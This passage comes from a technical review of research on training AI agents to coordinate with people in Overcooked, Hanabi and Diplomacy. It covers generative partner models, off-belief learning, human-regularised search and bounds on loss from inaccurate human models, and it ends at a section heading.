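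They also prove that for any fixed policy there is a private reward under which the policy is part of an equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing its policy alone. This gives little practical assurance that the method can represent any person who doesn't adapt, because a private reward that is always zero makes all behaviour equally good for the partner and so already satisfies the statement. A second result shows that some distribution of private rewards would produce an agent nearly as good as one trained with the real human population, but to find that distribution, a designer would need to know what people want.

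So the method uses no recordings in training, but it still relies on knowledge about people. The researchers chose the list of events and the range of weights because they believed that human preferences in a kitchen concern ingredients and deliveries. That belief seems to have been good enough for Overcooked. Yu and colleagues report that their agent earned higher rewards than rival methods when paired with clones, scripted partners and real people, and participants rated it the most assistive. Its lead was larger with the scripted partners, which the researchers had made sure used strategies unlike those in the training population.

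### A model that produces new partners

The methods discussed so far use either a single model that imitates people or a fixed set of simulated partners. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces GAMMA, a method that trains a model to generate new partners. The model can learn from human data or data from simulated partners.

A single clone mixes together the people it learned from. Suppose half of the recorded players go round a loop clockwise and half anticlockwise. A clone that chooses afresh at each step may turn one way and then the other, like neither group. GAMMA adds a *latent variable* z, a list of 16 numbers that stands for a player's style and stays the same for a whole round. One network, the encoder, reads a recorded round τ and estimates which z would account for it. Another, the decoder, predicts the player's next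 action from z and from what has happened so far. Training the two together means minimising

L = −E[ Σₜ log p(bₜ | z, hₜ) ] + β KL( q(z | τ) ‖ N(0, I) )

Here bₜ is the player's action at step t, hₜ is the history up to then, p is the decoder's prediction and q is the encoder's estimate. The first term is the same kind of loss as in behavioural cloning, except that the prediction may now depend on style. The second term measures how much the encoder's estimates differ from a standard bell curve around zero, and β sets its weight. Without the second term, the encoder could give every recorded round its own isolated code, and the decoder would produce nonsense from codes drawn from the space between them.

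The trained decoder can act as a partner. At the start of each round, the program draws a new z from the bell curve, the decoder plays in that style, and the agent learns to respond by ordinary reinforcement learning. Many of these partners behave like blends of players in the data, so the agent is no longer limited to a fixed list of partners.

Liang and colleagues also combined a few human recordings with a large amount of synthetic play. They trained the model on 100,000 simulated rounds, then passed the human games through the encoder and averaged the codes. During the agent's training, they drew z from a bell curve centred on that average instead of zero, so that more of the partners resembled people. They also adjusted the decoder with the human games. The model thus learned how to cook from simulated play, and the human games added information about how people tend to cook. Yang and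 colleagues' improved clone similarly started from a self-play agent's weights.

### People against populations, on two kitchens

The team tested nine agents with 80 people in one-minute games. They used two kitchens, the familiar Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter, a harder version in which players can make onion or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. The table gives the average reward with human partners. "Direct" agents trained with the population or the clone itself, so the direct entry for human recordings is the human-aware agent. "Generated" agents trained with partners from a GAMMA model of the same data.

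| Source of training partners | Counter Circuit, direct | Counter Circuit, generated | Multi-strategy, direct | Multi-strategy, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play population | 26 | 58 | 34 | 65 |
| CoMeDi population | 57 | 72 | 27 | 35 |
| Maximum-entropy population | 76 | 81 | 64 | 88 |
| Human recordings | 54 | 60 | 85 | 78 |
| Maximum-entropy population and human recordings | – | 91 | – | 93 |

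The maximum-entropy method resembles Fictitious Co-Play but rewards the partners for behaving unpredictably as a group. CoMeDi trains partners to work badly with one another, so each must find its own way to do the task. It also includes a safeguard against partners that sabotage the game.

These results reverse the finding of Strouse and colleagues. The human-aware agent scored twice as high as Fictitious Co-Play in Counter Circuit and two and a half times as high in the harder kitchen, where it beat every agent trained directly with a synthetic population. It had more human data this time. Liang and colleagues used the 15 games from 2019 for Counter Circuit. For the new kitchen, they report 38 shorter games in one appendix but 11 available for training in another.

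Fictitious Co-Play, however, was trained with only eight self-play agents instead of 32. In the original tests, that reduction lowered deliveries from 10.6 to 9.1, so it probably explains only part of the difference. The maximum-entropy population easily beat the human-aware agent in Counter Circuit but lost to it in the harder kitchen. Whether a synthetic population beats human data seems to depend on the population and the kitchen.

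The combination of synthetic and human data scored highest in both kitchens, but by less than Liang and colleagues report in their text. They write that it surpassed the most competitive earlier methods by 60% and 43%, but in their results table its lead over the best of these was 20% in Counter Circuit and 9% in the harder kitchen. The 9% lead, over the human-aware agent, was not significant (p = .43). Some of their other p-values are as small as 10⁻¹¹³, which a test that counted each of 80 people once could hardly produce from these scores. The tests probably treated repeated observations of the same person as independent. If so, even the significant differences are less certain than they look.

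The fairest estimate of what the recordings added comes from comparing the two agents that share a maximum-entropy population and a generative model. Human data raised the score from 81 to 91 in Counter Circuit and from 88 to 93 in the harder kitchen. Going by the published standard errors, the first increase is probably real and the second could be chance. When the synthetic partners were already good, the recordings added half a soup or less per game.

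Relying too much on a few recordings could also do harm. In an earlier round of tests, Liang and colleagues compared adjusting only the decoder to the human games with adjusting the whole model. The agent from the fully adjusted model scored higher in Counter Circuit (92 against 83) but much lower in the harder kitchen (34 against 104). The researchers attributed this to overfitting, meaning the model had learned the peculiarities of a handful of games.

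### The population that never used tomatoes

CoMeDi scored poorly in the harder kitchen because the partners it produced for training never used tomatoes. Two cooks can ruin a pot if one is making onion soup and the other tomato soup, so CoMeDi's safeguard against sabotage discourages a population that contains both types. The agent trained with these partners scored 27 with people, some of whom presumably did use tomatoes. GAMMA learned from rounds without tomatoes, so the partners it generated ignored them too, which Liang and colleagues call a case of "garbage in, garbage out". The score rose only to 35.

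The onion-only population in Distant Tomato had the same gap, in this case because tomatoes were inefficient. Both times, a method designed to produce variety left out something that people do, and nothing in training could have revealed the omission because all the partners shared it. A few recordings of people making tomato soup would have revealed it. This may be why the human-aware agent did so well in the harder kitchen despite having only one clone to practise with.

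### Changing the kitchen instead of the partner

Changing the surroundings can also vary the situations an agent meets in training. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) returned to self-play, in which an agent trains with a copy of itself, but gave the pair a new kitchen in every round. Their program takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, places pots, onions, dishes and hatches at random, checks that the task is possible and may rotate the result. It can produce about 10¹⁷ kitchens. They excluded the standard five from training to use them as a test.

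According to Jha and colleagues, training in new kitchens helps an agent work with new partners because it teaches general habits. An agent in a fixed kitchen learns a sequence of moves, such as going to the third square from the left and pressing "interact", which fails if a partner is standing there. When the kitchen changes each time, only more general habits work, such as bringing onions to whichever pot needs them and keeping out of the other cook's way.

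The researchers first tried this in a small game in which two players must enter different green squares. When the squares stayed in fixed positions, self-play agents from separate runs often failed to coordinate. Agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play did better, but failed when the researchers moved the squares. Agents trained on random positions reached 0.931 of the maximum reward on a layout they had never seen, with partners they had not trained with. A player who always responds perfectly would reach 0.955.

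The study with people used Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, with 40 participants for each. The cross-environment agent had not trained in either kitchen, yet it scored significantly higher than Fictitious Co-Play, which had. It scored lower than E3T, a form of self-play that mixes random actions into the partner's behaviour and trains the agent to predict what its partner will do. Participants nevertheless rated the cross-environment agent higher. It collided with them least often, and Jha and colleagues suspect that it delivers fewer soups because it gives way to people who play inefficiently. None of the agents in the study had trained on human data.

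Zhang and colleagues found a limit to this approach in a foraging game. Two players move on a grid with two goals and earn a reward only if both reach the same goal and stay there. Agents trained by self-play on many goal positions handled new positions well with their own training partner, but they still relied on conventions that strangers didn't share. They scored lower with a stranger, and when the positions were also new, they scored about half as much as an agent trained on varied positions and varied partners.

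The contrast with the green squares may arise because the foraging game sometimes requires one player to yield. If each player heads for the nearest green square, they will often end up on different squares, as the game requires. In the foraging game, the same rule can send them to different goals, and then one must give up its goal and join the other. Random positions don't determine which player should yield, so each pair may settle this in its own way.

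Zhang and colleagues therefore combined both kinds of variety in *Cross-Environment Co-Play*. They trained six self-play partners on generated kitchens and saved copies of each at three stages of training. They then trained a final agent with all these copies, also on generated kitchens. They also required the agent to predict the next situation in the game, which it can't do well without anticipating its partner. In a test with 73 people, divided between the Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit kitchens, the agent scored significantly higher than five rivals, although four of them had trained on these kitchens and it had not.

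Scores with unfamiliar machine partners fell clearly when the researchers removed the prediction task, so variety alone does not explain the result. The most varied partners also did not produce the best agent. Zhang and colleagues measured how differently the partners in each population act in the same situation, on a scale where zero means identical behaviour. The value was 0.30 for their own partners, 0.31 for Fictitious Co-Play's and 0.43 for CoMeDi's.

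*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that the kind of variety matters more than the amount. The method leaves the kitchen unchanged but penalises training partners for coming near certain situations, so that they have to work around them. A partner who avoids one stretch of floor learns another route, but one who avoids the dish dispenser becomes useless, so the program gradually stops blocking situations that the task depends on. When the researchers chose which situations to block purely at random instead, cross-play scores in Counter Circuit fell from 168 points to 119. Blocking more than one situation at a time also usually made things worse.

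In tests with 40 people, the agent trained this way had the highest average score in all five standard kitchens. Kang and colleagues compared it with agents including Fictitious Co-Play, GAMMA and the cross-environment agent, but they list no human-aware agent in the comparison. They tuned their own method's settings for each environment and trained Fictitious Co-Play for 30 million steps, whereas Strouse and colleagues had used a billion.

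### What the comparisons can separate

The table lists the studies with human participants. "Human data" means recordings used to train at least one of the agents compared, and the last column names the agent with the highest score.

| Study | Human data in training | Tested with | Kitchens | Highest score with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | 12–17 games per kitchen, half for training | 60 people | 5 | Human-aware agent |
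| Strouse and colleagues | 5 games per kitchen, half for training | 114 people | 5 | Fictitious Co-Play |
| Yu and colleagues | None for the winning agent | People, clones and scripted partners | 5 | Hidden-utility self-play |
| Liang and colleagues | 15 games in one kitchen, up to 38 shorter ones in the other | 80 people | 2 | GAMMA with synthetic and human data |
| Jha and colleagues | None | 80 people | 2 | E3T (the cross-environment agent had better ratings) |
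| Kang and colleagues | None | 40 people | 5 | State blocking |
| Zhang and colleagues | None | 73 people | 2 | Cross-Environment Co-Play |

The studies agree that self-play in one fixed kitchen prepares agents poorly for working with people, but that agents can learn to work well with strangers in these kitchens without recordings of human games. Varied experience is therefore enough for a large gain, which supports the rival explanation to that extent. Likeness to people may still contribute, because the successful synthetic partners are like people in some relevant way. They may be slow, want tomatoes or take a longer route, and the researchers who gave them those traits already knew that people have them.

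Since 2021, only Liang and colleagues have clearly tested a human-aware agent and agents trained with synthetic populations on the same people, and their result was mixed. The three most recent studies compare ways of producing variety with one another, so they don't show whether human data would have done better. In every study except that of Jha and colleagues, the researchers' own new method also scored highest. Fictitious Co-Play beat all its rivals in the study that introduced it, but lost in each of the four later studies that name it among the agents tested with people. Newer methods may be better, but other teams also ran Fictitious Co-Play with fewer partners or less training.

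An experiment to separate the effect of partners' likeness to people from the effect of their variety would have to keep the number of partners and their spread of skill the same. One agent would train with, say, 30 clones of different people and another with 30 machines of matching skill. Both would use the same learning algorithm and then be tested with new people. None of the seven studies did this, and none steadily increased the number of recorded games to find the point, if there is one, at which training with human data works better than training with a good population of machine partners.

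This answer is also limited to kitchens where both players can see everything. In those kitchens, an agent trained on enough situations can often coordinate without knowing its partner's conventions. Gessler and colleagues designed new kitchens in which one cook knows something the other does not, such as the recipe. Agents trained on a wide range of situations in these kitchens still failed to coordinate with partners they had not trained with.

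## What does human data add in games that depend on conventions?

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Researchers use it to study coordination under hidden information, which the standard Overcooked kitchens lack. In the two-player version, each player holds five cards from a deck of 50. The deck has five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The players try to build one pile per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each card added scores a point, so the maximum score is 25.

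On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. The team starts with eight hint tokens, uses one for each hint and gets one back for each discard and each completed pile. The team loses a life when a player plays a card that doesn't fit any pile, and a team that loses all three lives usually scores zero. Pairs of people on the website Hanab.live average 17 points, according to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021).

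### Why people can't read a self-play code

A player needs two hints to learn both the colour and the number of a card, and the team doesn't have enough hints to do this for every card. Hints therefore have to carry extra meaning. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a partner who points out a green card. The rules guarantee that the card is green, so this is *grounded* information. If the players have agreed to name a colour only when the card is playable, the hint also means "play this card" by convention.

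In the 2020 paper that introduced the lever game, Hu and colleagues examined the hint conventions of agents trained with SAD, a leading self-play method for Hanabi. One agent hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". Neither meaning is related to the colour, so a person can't work out the convention by thinking about the game. Twelve SAD agents averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves and 2.52 with one another. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed the game as a test for AI, teams of independently trained agents had scored only slightly above zero.

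### Other-Play: shuffling the colours

The colours in Hanabi are interchangeable. If someone swapped every red card with a blue one, the game would stay the same. Hu and colleagues call such a relabelling a symmetry, and five colours allow 120 of them. Their method, *Other-Play*, trains an agent to maximise

E_φ[ V(π, φ(π)) ]

where φ is a randomly chosen relabelling and φ(π) is the agent's own policy with the colours renamed. In practice, each player sees the colours through its own random shuffle in every training game. A code in which blue means "discard your first card" then fails, because the partner may see that blue as yellow. In the lever game, the shuffle mixes up the nine identical levers but leaves the 0.9 lever alone, so the agent learns to pull that one.

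With Other-Play, the average score between different SAD agents rose from 2.52 to 15.32. Training the agents instead to predict whether their own cards were playable, without using the symmetries, raised it to 17.65. Combining the two raised it to 22.07. The colour codes were therefore only part of the problem. Other-Play also requires the designer to list the symmetries, and shuffling the colours can leave in place a code that treats them all alike. One agent still used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

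The researchers tested the method with 20 members of a board game club, who each played one game with the Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. To reduce the effect of luck, they used each shuffled deck in two games, played by different people, one with each agent. Teams with the Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 points, compared with 9.15 for teams with the self-play agent, and did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on three (p = .004). Teams kept their points if they lost their last life, although the usual rules would have scored those games zero. This happened in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent.

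The self-play agent in this test had averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in their random starting weights. As in the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, good cross-play scores did not reveal the problems that appeared with people.

### Off-belief learning: starting from the plain facts

Off-belief learning doesn't need a list of symmetries. It separates two assumptions that self-play makes together, one about what a partner's past actions meant and one about what the partner will do next. Let h be everything a player has seen so far, and let b₀(s | h) be the probability that the true situation is s if a fixed policy π₀ had chosen all past actions. The new policy, π₁, chooses actions with a high value of

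Q(a | h) = Σₛ b₀(s | h) · (expected reward from taking a in s, with everyone following π₁ afterwards)

At the first level, π₀ plays at random. A random player is equally likely to name green whether or not the green card is playable, so the hint shows only that the card is green. But from then on, the agent expects both players to act sensibly on what they know, so it is worth sharing useful facts.

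Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with another version of the cat-or-dog guessing game. Bob earns 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch on a light without penalty, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game for 1 point. Self-play agents used the light as a code and earned 10 points with their own training partners, but about half the pairs of agents that had not trained together misread the code and lost 10. Agents trained with off-belief learning removed the barrier and earned 5 points with every partner. An agent trained as a best response to a random partner ended the game for 1 point, because it expected Bob to guess at random even if he saw the animal.

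In Hanabi, agents can score nearly 21 points without any conventions. A first-level agent averaged 20.92 points with itself and 20.85 with agents from other training runs. Both the colour and the number were known for more than 60% of the cards it played.

The researchers then repeated the process, using each level as π₀ for the next. A second-level agent assumes its partner shares useful facts. If the partner avoids a move that looks good, the agent infers the partner probably knows of a problem. These inferences go beyond the plain facts, but they follow from reasoning about the game, so separate training runs reach similar ones. By the fourth level, agents from different runs averaged 23.76 points when they played together.

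With a clone of human players, the score rose from 13.56 at the first level to 16.76 at the fourth, while an Other-Play agent scored 8.55. The researchers did not test the method with real people. They note that people often adapt to one another during a game, which their agents can't do, and that people discard cards in a deliberately predictable way. Some human conventions are habits of a particular community, and an agent can't derive those from the rules.

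### Staying close to the way people play

Both methods above choose among possible conventions without looking at what people do. *Human-regularised search* starts from a cloned human policy and moves away from it only when the gain is large enough. Let τ(a) be the probability that the clone gives to action a, and let Q(a) be the reward that the agent expects from it. The agent chooses the policy that maximises

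Σₐ π(a) Q(a) − λ KL(π ‖ τ), where KL(π ‖ τ) = Σₐ π(a) log( π(a) / τ(a) )

The second sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the agent plays exactly like the clone and grows as the two policies move apart. The number λ sets the price of that difference. At the maximum, Q(a) − λ log(π(a)/τ(a)) has to be equal for all actions, since otherwise the agent could gain by shifting some probability from one to another. Rearranging gives

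π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp( Q(a) / λ )

where the sign ∝ means that the right-hand sides must still be divided by their total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose people choose the first of two actions 90% of the time, so τ = (0.9, 0.1), but the second is worth more, with Q = (1, 2). With λ = 1, the weights are 0.9e and 0.1e², or about 2.45 and 0.74, so the agent's policy is about (0.77, 0.23) and still mostly follows the human habit. With λ = 0.25, the policy is about (0.14, 0.86), so the agent usually takes the better action. The two actions are equally likely when λ is about 0.46. As λ grows, the policy approaches (0.9, 0.1), which is pure imitation. As λ approaches zero, the agent always takes the action with the highest expected reward and uses human habits only to break exact ties.

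The formula suits games with conventions. When two hints have the same expected reward, the agent chooses between them as people do, but if one action would lose the game, the difference in Q outweighs people's habits. An action that people take a tenth as often as another has to be worth about 2.3λ more before the agent is equally likely to choose it.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, used the formula in an agent called piKL3. They began with about 240,000 two-player games from the website BoardGameArena, unfiltered for skill. The average score in the training games was 15.88. A clone of these players predicted 64% of human moves in games held back for testing.

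The researchers used the clone in three steps. First, they ran the search with λ values centred on 1, 2, 5 and 10 to represent different skill levels, since a lower λ gives stronger play, and trained a new human model on the resulting games. Then they trained an agent as a best response to this model, with a slight pull towards the clone (λ = 0.1), because an ordinary best response may find odd moves that make one particular neural network play better but would confuse a person. Finally, the agent searched again during the actual games to avoid disastrous moves in situations it had not met in training, while staying close to its trained policy (λ = 2).

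### Hanabi with beginners and experts

In their first test, Hu and colleagues had 56 people of varied skill each play with three partners in random order. One was piKL3, another was an ordinary best response to the clone, and the third was a human expert with more than 500 hours of play. All players were anonymous, and the agents paused before difficult moves so that their speed wouldn't give them away. The table shows average scores grouped by how participants rated their own skill. The total also includes two newcomers.

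| Participants | With a human expert | With the best response to the clone | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| Experts (14) | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |

Both agents scored higher overall than the human experts, but the standard errors were between 1.3 and 1.5 points, so chance could explain the lead. The two agents did not differ significantly. The experts did far better with one another than with either agent. According to the researchers, expert players have converged on a few well-known sets of conventions and tend to play on sites other than the one that supplied the data. An agent trained on recorded games learns the habits of the people who played them, and its later partners may have different habits.

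In a second test, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games and were paid $0.60 per point. They averaged 22.23 points over 113 games with piKL3 and 21.21 over 111 games with the ordinary best response (p = .097). They got a perfect score in 32% of games with piKL3 and 23% with the best response (p = .058). Neither difference is significant at the usual .05 threshold, and both p-values match one-sided tests, which give half the value of two-sided ones. The extra regularisation may well help, but these games don't establish that it does.

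These results also don't show how much human data helps, because both agents learned from the same recordings. Hu and colleagues mention that methods without human data score around 16 with a similar clone, while their two agents score around 23. They don't consider this a fair comparison, because their ordinary best response had trained with the same clone it was tested with.

### Diplomacy, where partners are also rivals

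Diplomacy provides the comparison with people that the Hanabi tests lack. Seven players command units on a map of Europe and try to control a majority of its 34 supply centres. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. Only one player can win, but a unit can support another player's move, and winning is almost impossible without such help. The game therefore mixes cooperation with competition and isn't a common-payoff game. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk or exchange messages, so they have to read each other's intentions from their moves.

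Bakhtin and colleagues used the same penalty for departing from a human clone, but varied its strength, λ, between players. When their agent, Diplodocus, planned a turn, it assumed that each player's λ was drawn from a range of values, so some stayed close to human habits and others pursued reward more freely. It then chose its own move with a low λ, which made the move close to a best response to players who are human-like but blunder less than the clone.

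Four agents played in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had six people and one agent, and the people didn't know which player was the agent. If a game ended without a winner, each player's score was the square of their number of supply centres, divided by the sum of all seven players' squares. Seven equally skilled players would each average 14.3%.

| Agent | Use of human data | Average score | Rank among 43 players |
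|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty for departing from the clone | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a weaker penalty for some players in training | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Best response to the clone | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% | 32 |

The ranks are based on a rating that adjusts for the strength of opponents, and they include only players with at least five games. Each average has a standard error of three or four percentage points. The three agents that used human data therefore did clearly better than DORA, which trained by self-play and had reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of the game. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the results don't clearly distinguish Diplodocus's performance from BRBot's or show that Diplodocus beats the best human players.

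An agent called DNVI began as an imitation of people, but its predictions of human moves got worse as it continued training through plain self-play. Its average score against a mixed group of machine players was 15%, compared with 28% and 29% for the two versions of Diplodocus. The penalty for departing from human play prevents this drift because it applies throughout training.

A high score in Diplomacy can come from outmanoeuvring people as well as from cooperating with them. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and all three named a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with. That suggests its moves made sense to people, but the evidence is only the opinion of three reviewers.

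### How many recordings does Hanabi need?

A common test has since made it possible to compare Hanabi agents with and without human data. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built proxy humans from 101,096 two-player games on Hanab.live. The players follow the H-Group conventions, a set of strategies developed by the site's users. Models trained only to imitate these games lost all their lives in 11% to 18% of games when paired with themselves. The researchers trained them further through self-play, with a penalty for departing from human play, which cut such losses to 0.1% or less.

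They kept the proxies and most of the recordings private and released 1,858 two-player games for other researchers. The table gives each agent's average score over 1,000 games with the proxies.

| Agent | Human games used in training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to a clone, all data | About 101,000 | 22.6 |
| Off-belief learning, fourth level | None | 21.0 |
| Best response to a clone, released data | 1,858 | 19.4 |
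| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.0 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.9 |
| Self-play | None | 10.2 |
| Clone, released data | 1,858 | 2.1 |

Fictitious Co-Play, which beat the human-aware agent in the study by Strouse and colleagues, lost to it here by more than five points. Its training population contained 36 self-play agents, each saved at four stages of training. The loss fits the difference between the two games. In the kitchen, a partner who is slow or takes another route is still easy to understand. Here, training with machines that use private hint codes does little to prepare an agent for the codes that people use. However, the comparison rests on a single training run.

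Variety in training was a poor substitute for human data in this test, but off-belief learning, which controls how the agent reasons about the game, came close to matching it. Off-belief learning scored 1.6 points higher than the agent with 1,858 human games and about 1.6 points lower than the agent with all the data. The agent with all the data had an advantage because its clone and its test partners came from the same recordings. Two proxies playing together average 22.8, which leaves less than two points for human data to add to off-belief learning's score.

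As in Overcooked, predicting human actions well did not guarantee playing well. The clone trained on the released games predicted human actions better than off-belief learning or the best response did, but it scored only 2.1. A few isolated errors can ruin a game of Hanabi, because three misplayed cards reduce the score to zero.

Dizdarević and colleagues call testing their proxies with real people the ultimate validation, but they have not done it. So far, the narrow gap between off-belief learning and the best human-data agent has been measured only with machines that imitate one community of skilled players.

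### Conventions that people can follow

Designers can also write human conventions into an agent by hand. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared the Other-Play agent with SmartBot, which follows fixed rules. Each of 29 participants played three games with each agent, without knowing which was which. The researchers had expected the learned agent to score higher and be more popular, because it was trained to work with unfamiliar partners.

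Scores with SmartBot and with Other-Play, the learned agent, did not differ significantly (p = .709), but participants clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every question, including those about trust and teamwork, and generally viewed Other-Play negatively. More experienced players scored higher with SmartBot. With Other-Play, the link between experience and score was weaker and not significant (p = .087), perhaps because skill at ordinary Hanabi is less useful with a partner whose hints follow unfamiliar conventions.

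A sample of 29 people can't show that the two agents were equally good. The study also didn't include an agent trained on recordings, so it can't show whether people would have liked one better. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), a larger follow-up by the same group with 241 people, found that a team's score only weakly predicted which Hanabi agents people preferred. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) combined the two approaches, using an agent that learned Hanabi by playing with a rule-based agent that its designers had derived from human games.

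Another option is to tell the human partner about the convention. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (2023) used written instructions to steer agents towards one of two common human strategies for giving hints. People coordinated much better with these agents when they knew the instructions. With this approach, the human partner does some of the adapting, and the agent needs only a convention that someone can describe in words.

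Researchers can give language models conventions in the same way. Dizdarević and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with no special training in Hanabi, a description of the game and asked it for moves. It averaged 5.4 points with the two-player proxies, and 9.9 when the prompt also described the H-Group conventions. Its median score was zero in both cases, so it lost all its lives in at least half the games. In three-player games, describing the conventions made almost no difference (14.4 against 14.6), but even the lower score beat every other method the researchers tested under the same limits on data. However, they had no off-belief agent for three players, and they tested DeepSeek-R1 in only 100 games per setting.

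More recent work suggests that training can improve such scores considerably. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested 17 language models in games with two to five players and found that a small open model, after further training on Hanabi data, could match strong proprietary reasoning models. The benchmark measures how well language models play Hanabi. SAD scored 23.97 with itself but 2.52 with strangers, which is a reason to test separately whether people can follow the language models' hints.

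## How does an inaccurate model lead an agent astray?

No model of human behaviour predicts people exactly. Some errors are harmless because they don't change the agent's best response, but others can lead to poor results.

### When does an error change the choice?

Suppose an agent can start a joint plan or work alone. The joint plan pays 8 if the partner joins in and 1 if not, while working alone pays 3. If the partner joins with probability q, the joint plan is worth

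8q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 7q

which is more than 3 when q is above 2/7, or about 0.29. To choose correctly, the agent only needs to know on which side of 2/7 the true probability lies.

If the model's estimate of q is 0.4 when the true value is 0.2, the agent starts the joint plan and gets 2.4 on average, 0.6 less than the 3 it could have had. If the estimate is 0.5 when the true value is 0.9, the agent expects 4.5 on average and gets 7.3. This error is twice as large, but it doesn't lower the agent's average payoff, because the joint plan is the right choice at both values.

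If the predicted probability that the partner will join and the true probability, q, fall on opposite sides of the threshold, the agent loses 7 × |q − 2/7|. In this game, an agent can lose more by being too pessimistic than by being too optimistic. It loses 5 if it works alone when its partner would always have joined, but only 2 if it counts on a partner who never joins.

Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2023) formalise this idea in *Who Needs to Know?*, calling two partner policies *strategically equivalent* if exactly the same responses are best against both. In one of their examples, player X picks A or B and player Y picks C, D or E. Both players earn a point if A meets C or E, or if B meets D. X only has to know whether Y picks D more than half the time, not how Y divides the other picks between C and E. Similarly, drivers need to know which side of the road other people use but not where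 they are going.

A model of human behaviour can make many wrong predictions and still lead the agent to the best response. But high average accuracy doesn't guarantee a good choice, because the average counts every prediction equally. A model trained to imitate a person may predict 99% of their steps and still be wrong at the one corner where the agent has to decide whether to wait.

### How large can the loss be?

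A long game contains too many decisions to check each threshold separately. But if the model's errors are small everywhere, they can only reduce the agent's overall performance by a limited amount.

One way to measure the error is the *total variation distance* between the model's action probabilities and the person's, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. It is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the model gives zero probability to every action the person might take. For joining probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, it is 0.2. Assume that this distance is at most ε in every situation and that the reward at each step lies between 0 and R.

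The usual form of the result also discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is a number below 1. This has the same effect as ending the game with probability 1 − γ after each step, so γ = 0.9 corresponds to an average of 10 steps and γ = 0.99 to 100. The most anyone can earn is R/(1 − γ).

Now let the agent play the same policy π twice, once with the person and once with the model. Because their action probabilities differ by at most ε, one can match up the random draws so that both partners take the same action with probability at least 1 − ε. The two games stay identical until the partners first differ. By step t, counting from zero, each partner has made t + 1 choices, and the chance that they have differed at least once is at most (t + 1)ε. The expected rewards at that step therefore differ by at most (t + 1)εR. Adding up the discounted differences gives

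|V(π, μ) − V(π, μ̂)| ≤ εR Σₜ (t + 1)γᵗ = εR / (1 − γ)²

The square appears because an early disagreement can affect every later step. This is a version of the *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 to study how agents explore. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) states the lemma for a model that gets both the rewards and the next situation slightly wrong. Treating the partner as part of the agent's environment gives the version above.

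The lemma compares one policy with two partners, whereas a designer wants to compare two policies with the same person. Let π* be the best response to the person and π̂ the best response to the model. Then

V(π*, μ) − V(π̂, μ) = [V(π*, μ) − V(π*, μ̂)] + [V(π*, μ̂) − V(π̂, μ̂)] + [V(π̂, μ̂) − V(π̂, μ)]

The middle bracket is never positive, because no policy does better with the model than π̂. Each of the other brackets is at most εR/(1 − γ)², so the best response to the model loses at most

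2εR / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the limit on the loss is 2R, which is useful because the maximum possible reward is 10R. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 1,000R, but the maximum possible reward is only 100R, so the limit guarantees nothing. Carroll and colleagues trained their Overcooked agents with γ = 0.99. To guarantee a loss of at most a tenth of the maximum reward at that discount, the clone's probabilities would have to be within 0.0005 of the person's in every situation.

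The formula's limit is too high partly because it allows the chance of a disagreement to exceed 1. Lobel and Parr correct this and obtain the exact worst case for a single policy. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05, the corrected limit is 84R. Doubling it to compare two policies gives 168R, which is still more than the largest possible total reward. In their worst case, one wrong step leads to a state that gives no reward from then on.

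The likely loss in Overcooked is far below this limit, because a mispredicted step usually wastes a few moments and nobody can deliver a soup at every step. The formula is more useful for showing how the risk grows. Halving ε halves the possible loss, but making the game ten times longer multiplies it by a hundred. Better mathematics won't remove this dependence on length, and *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements have to come from how designers train the model.

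### Why clones are not accurate everywhere

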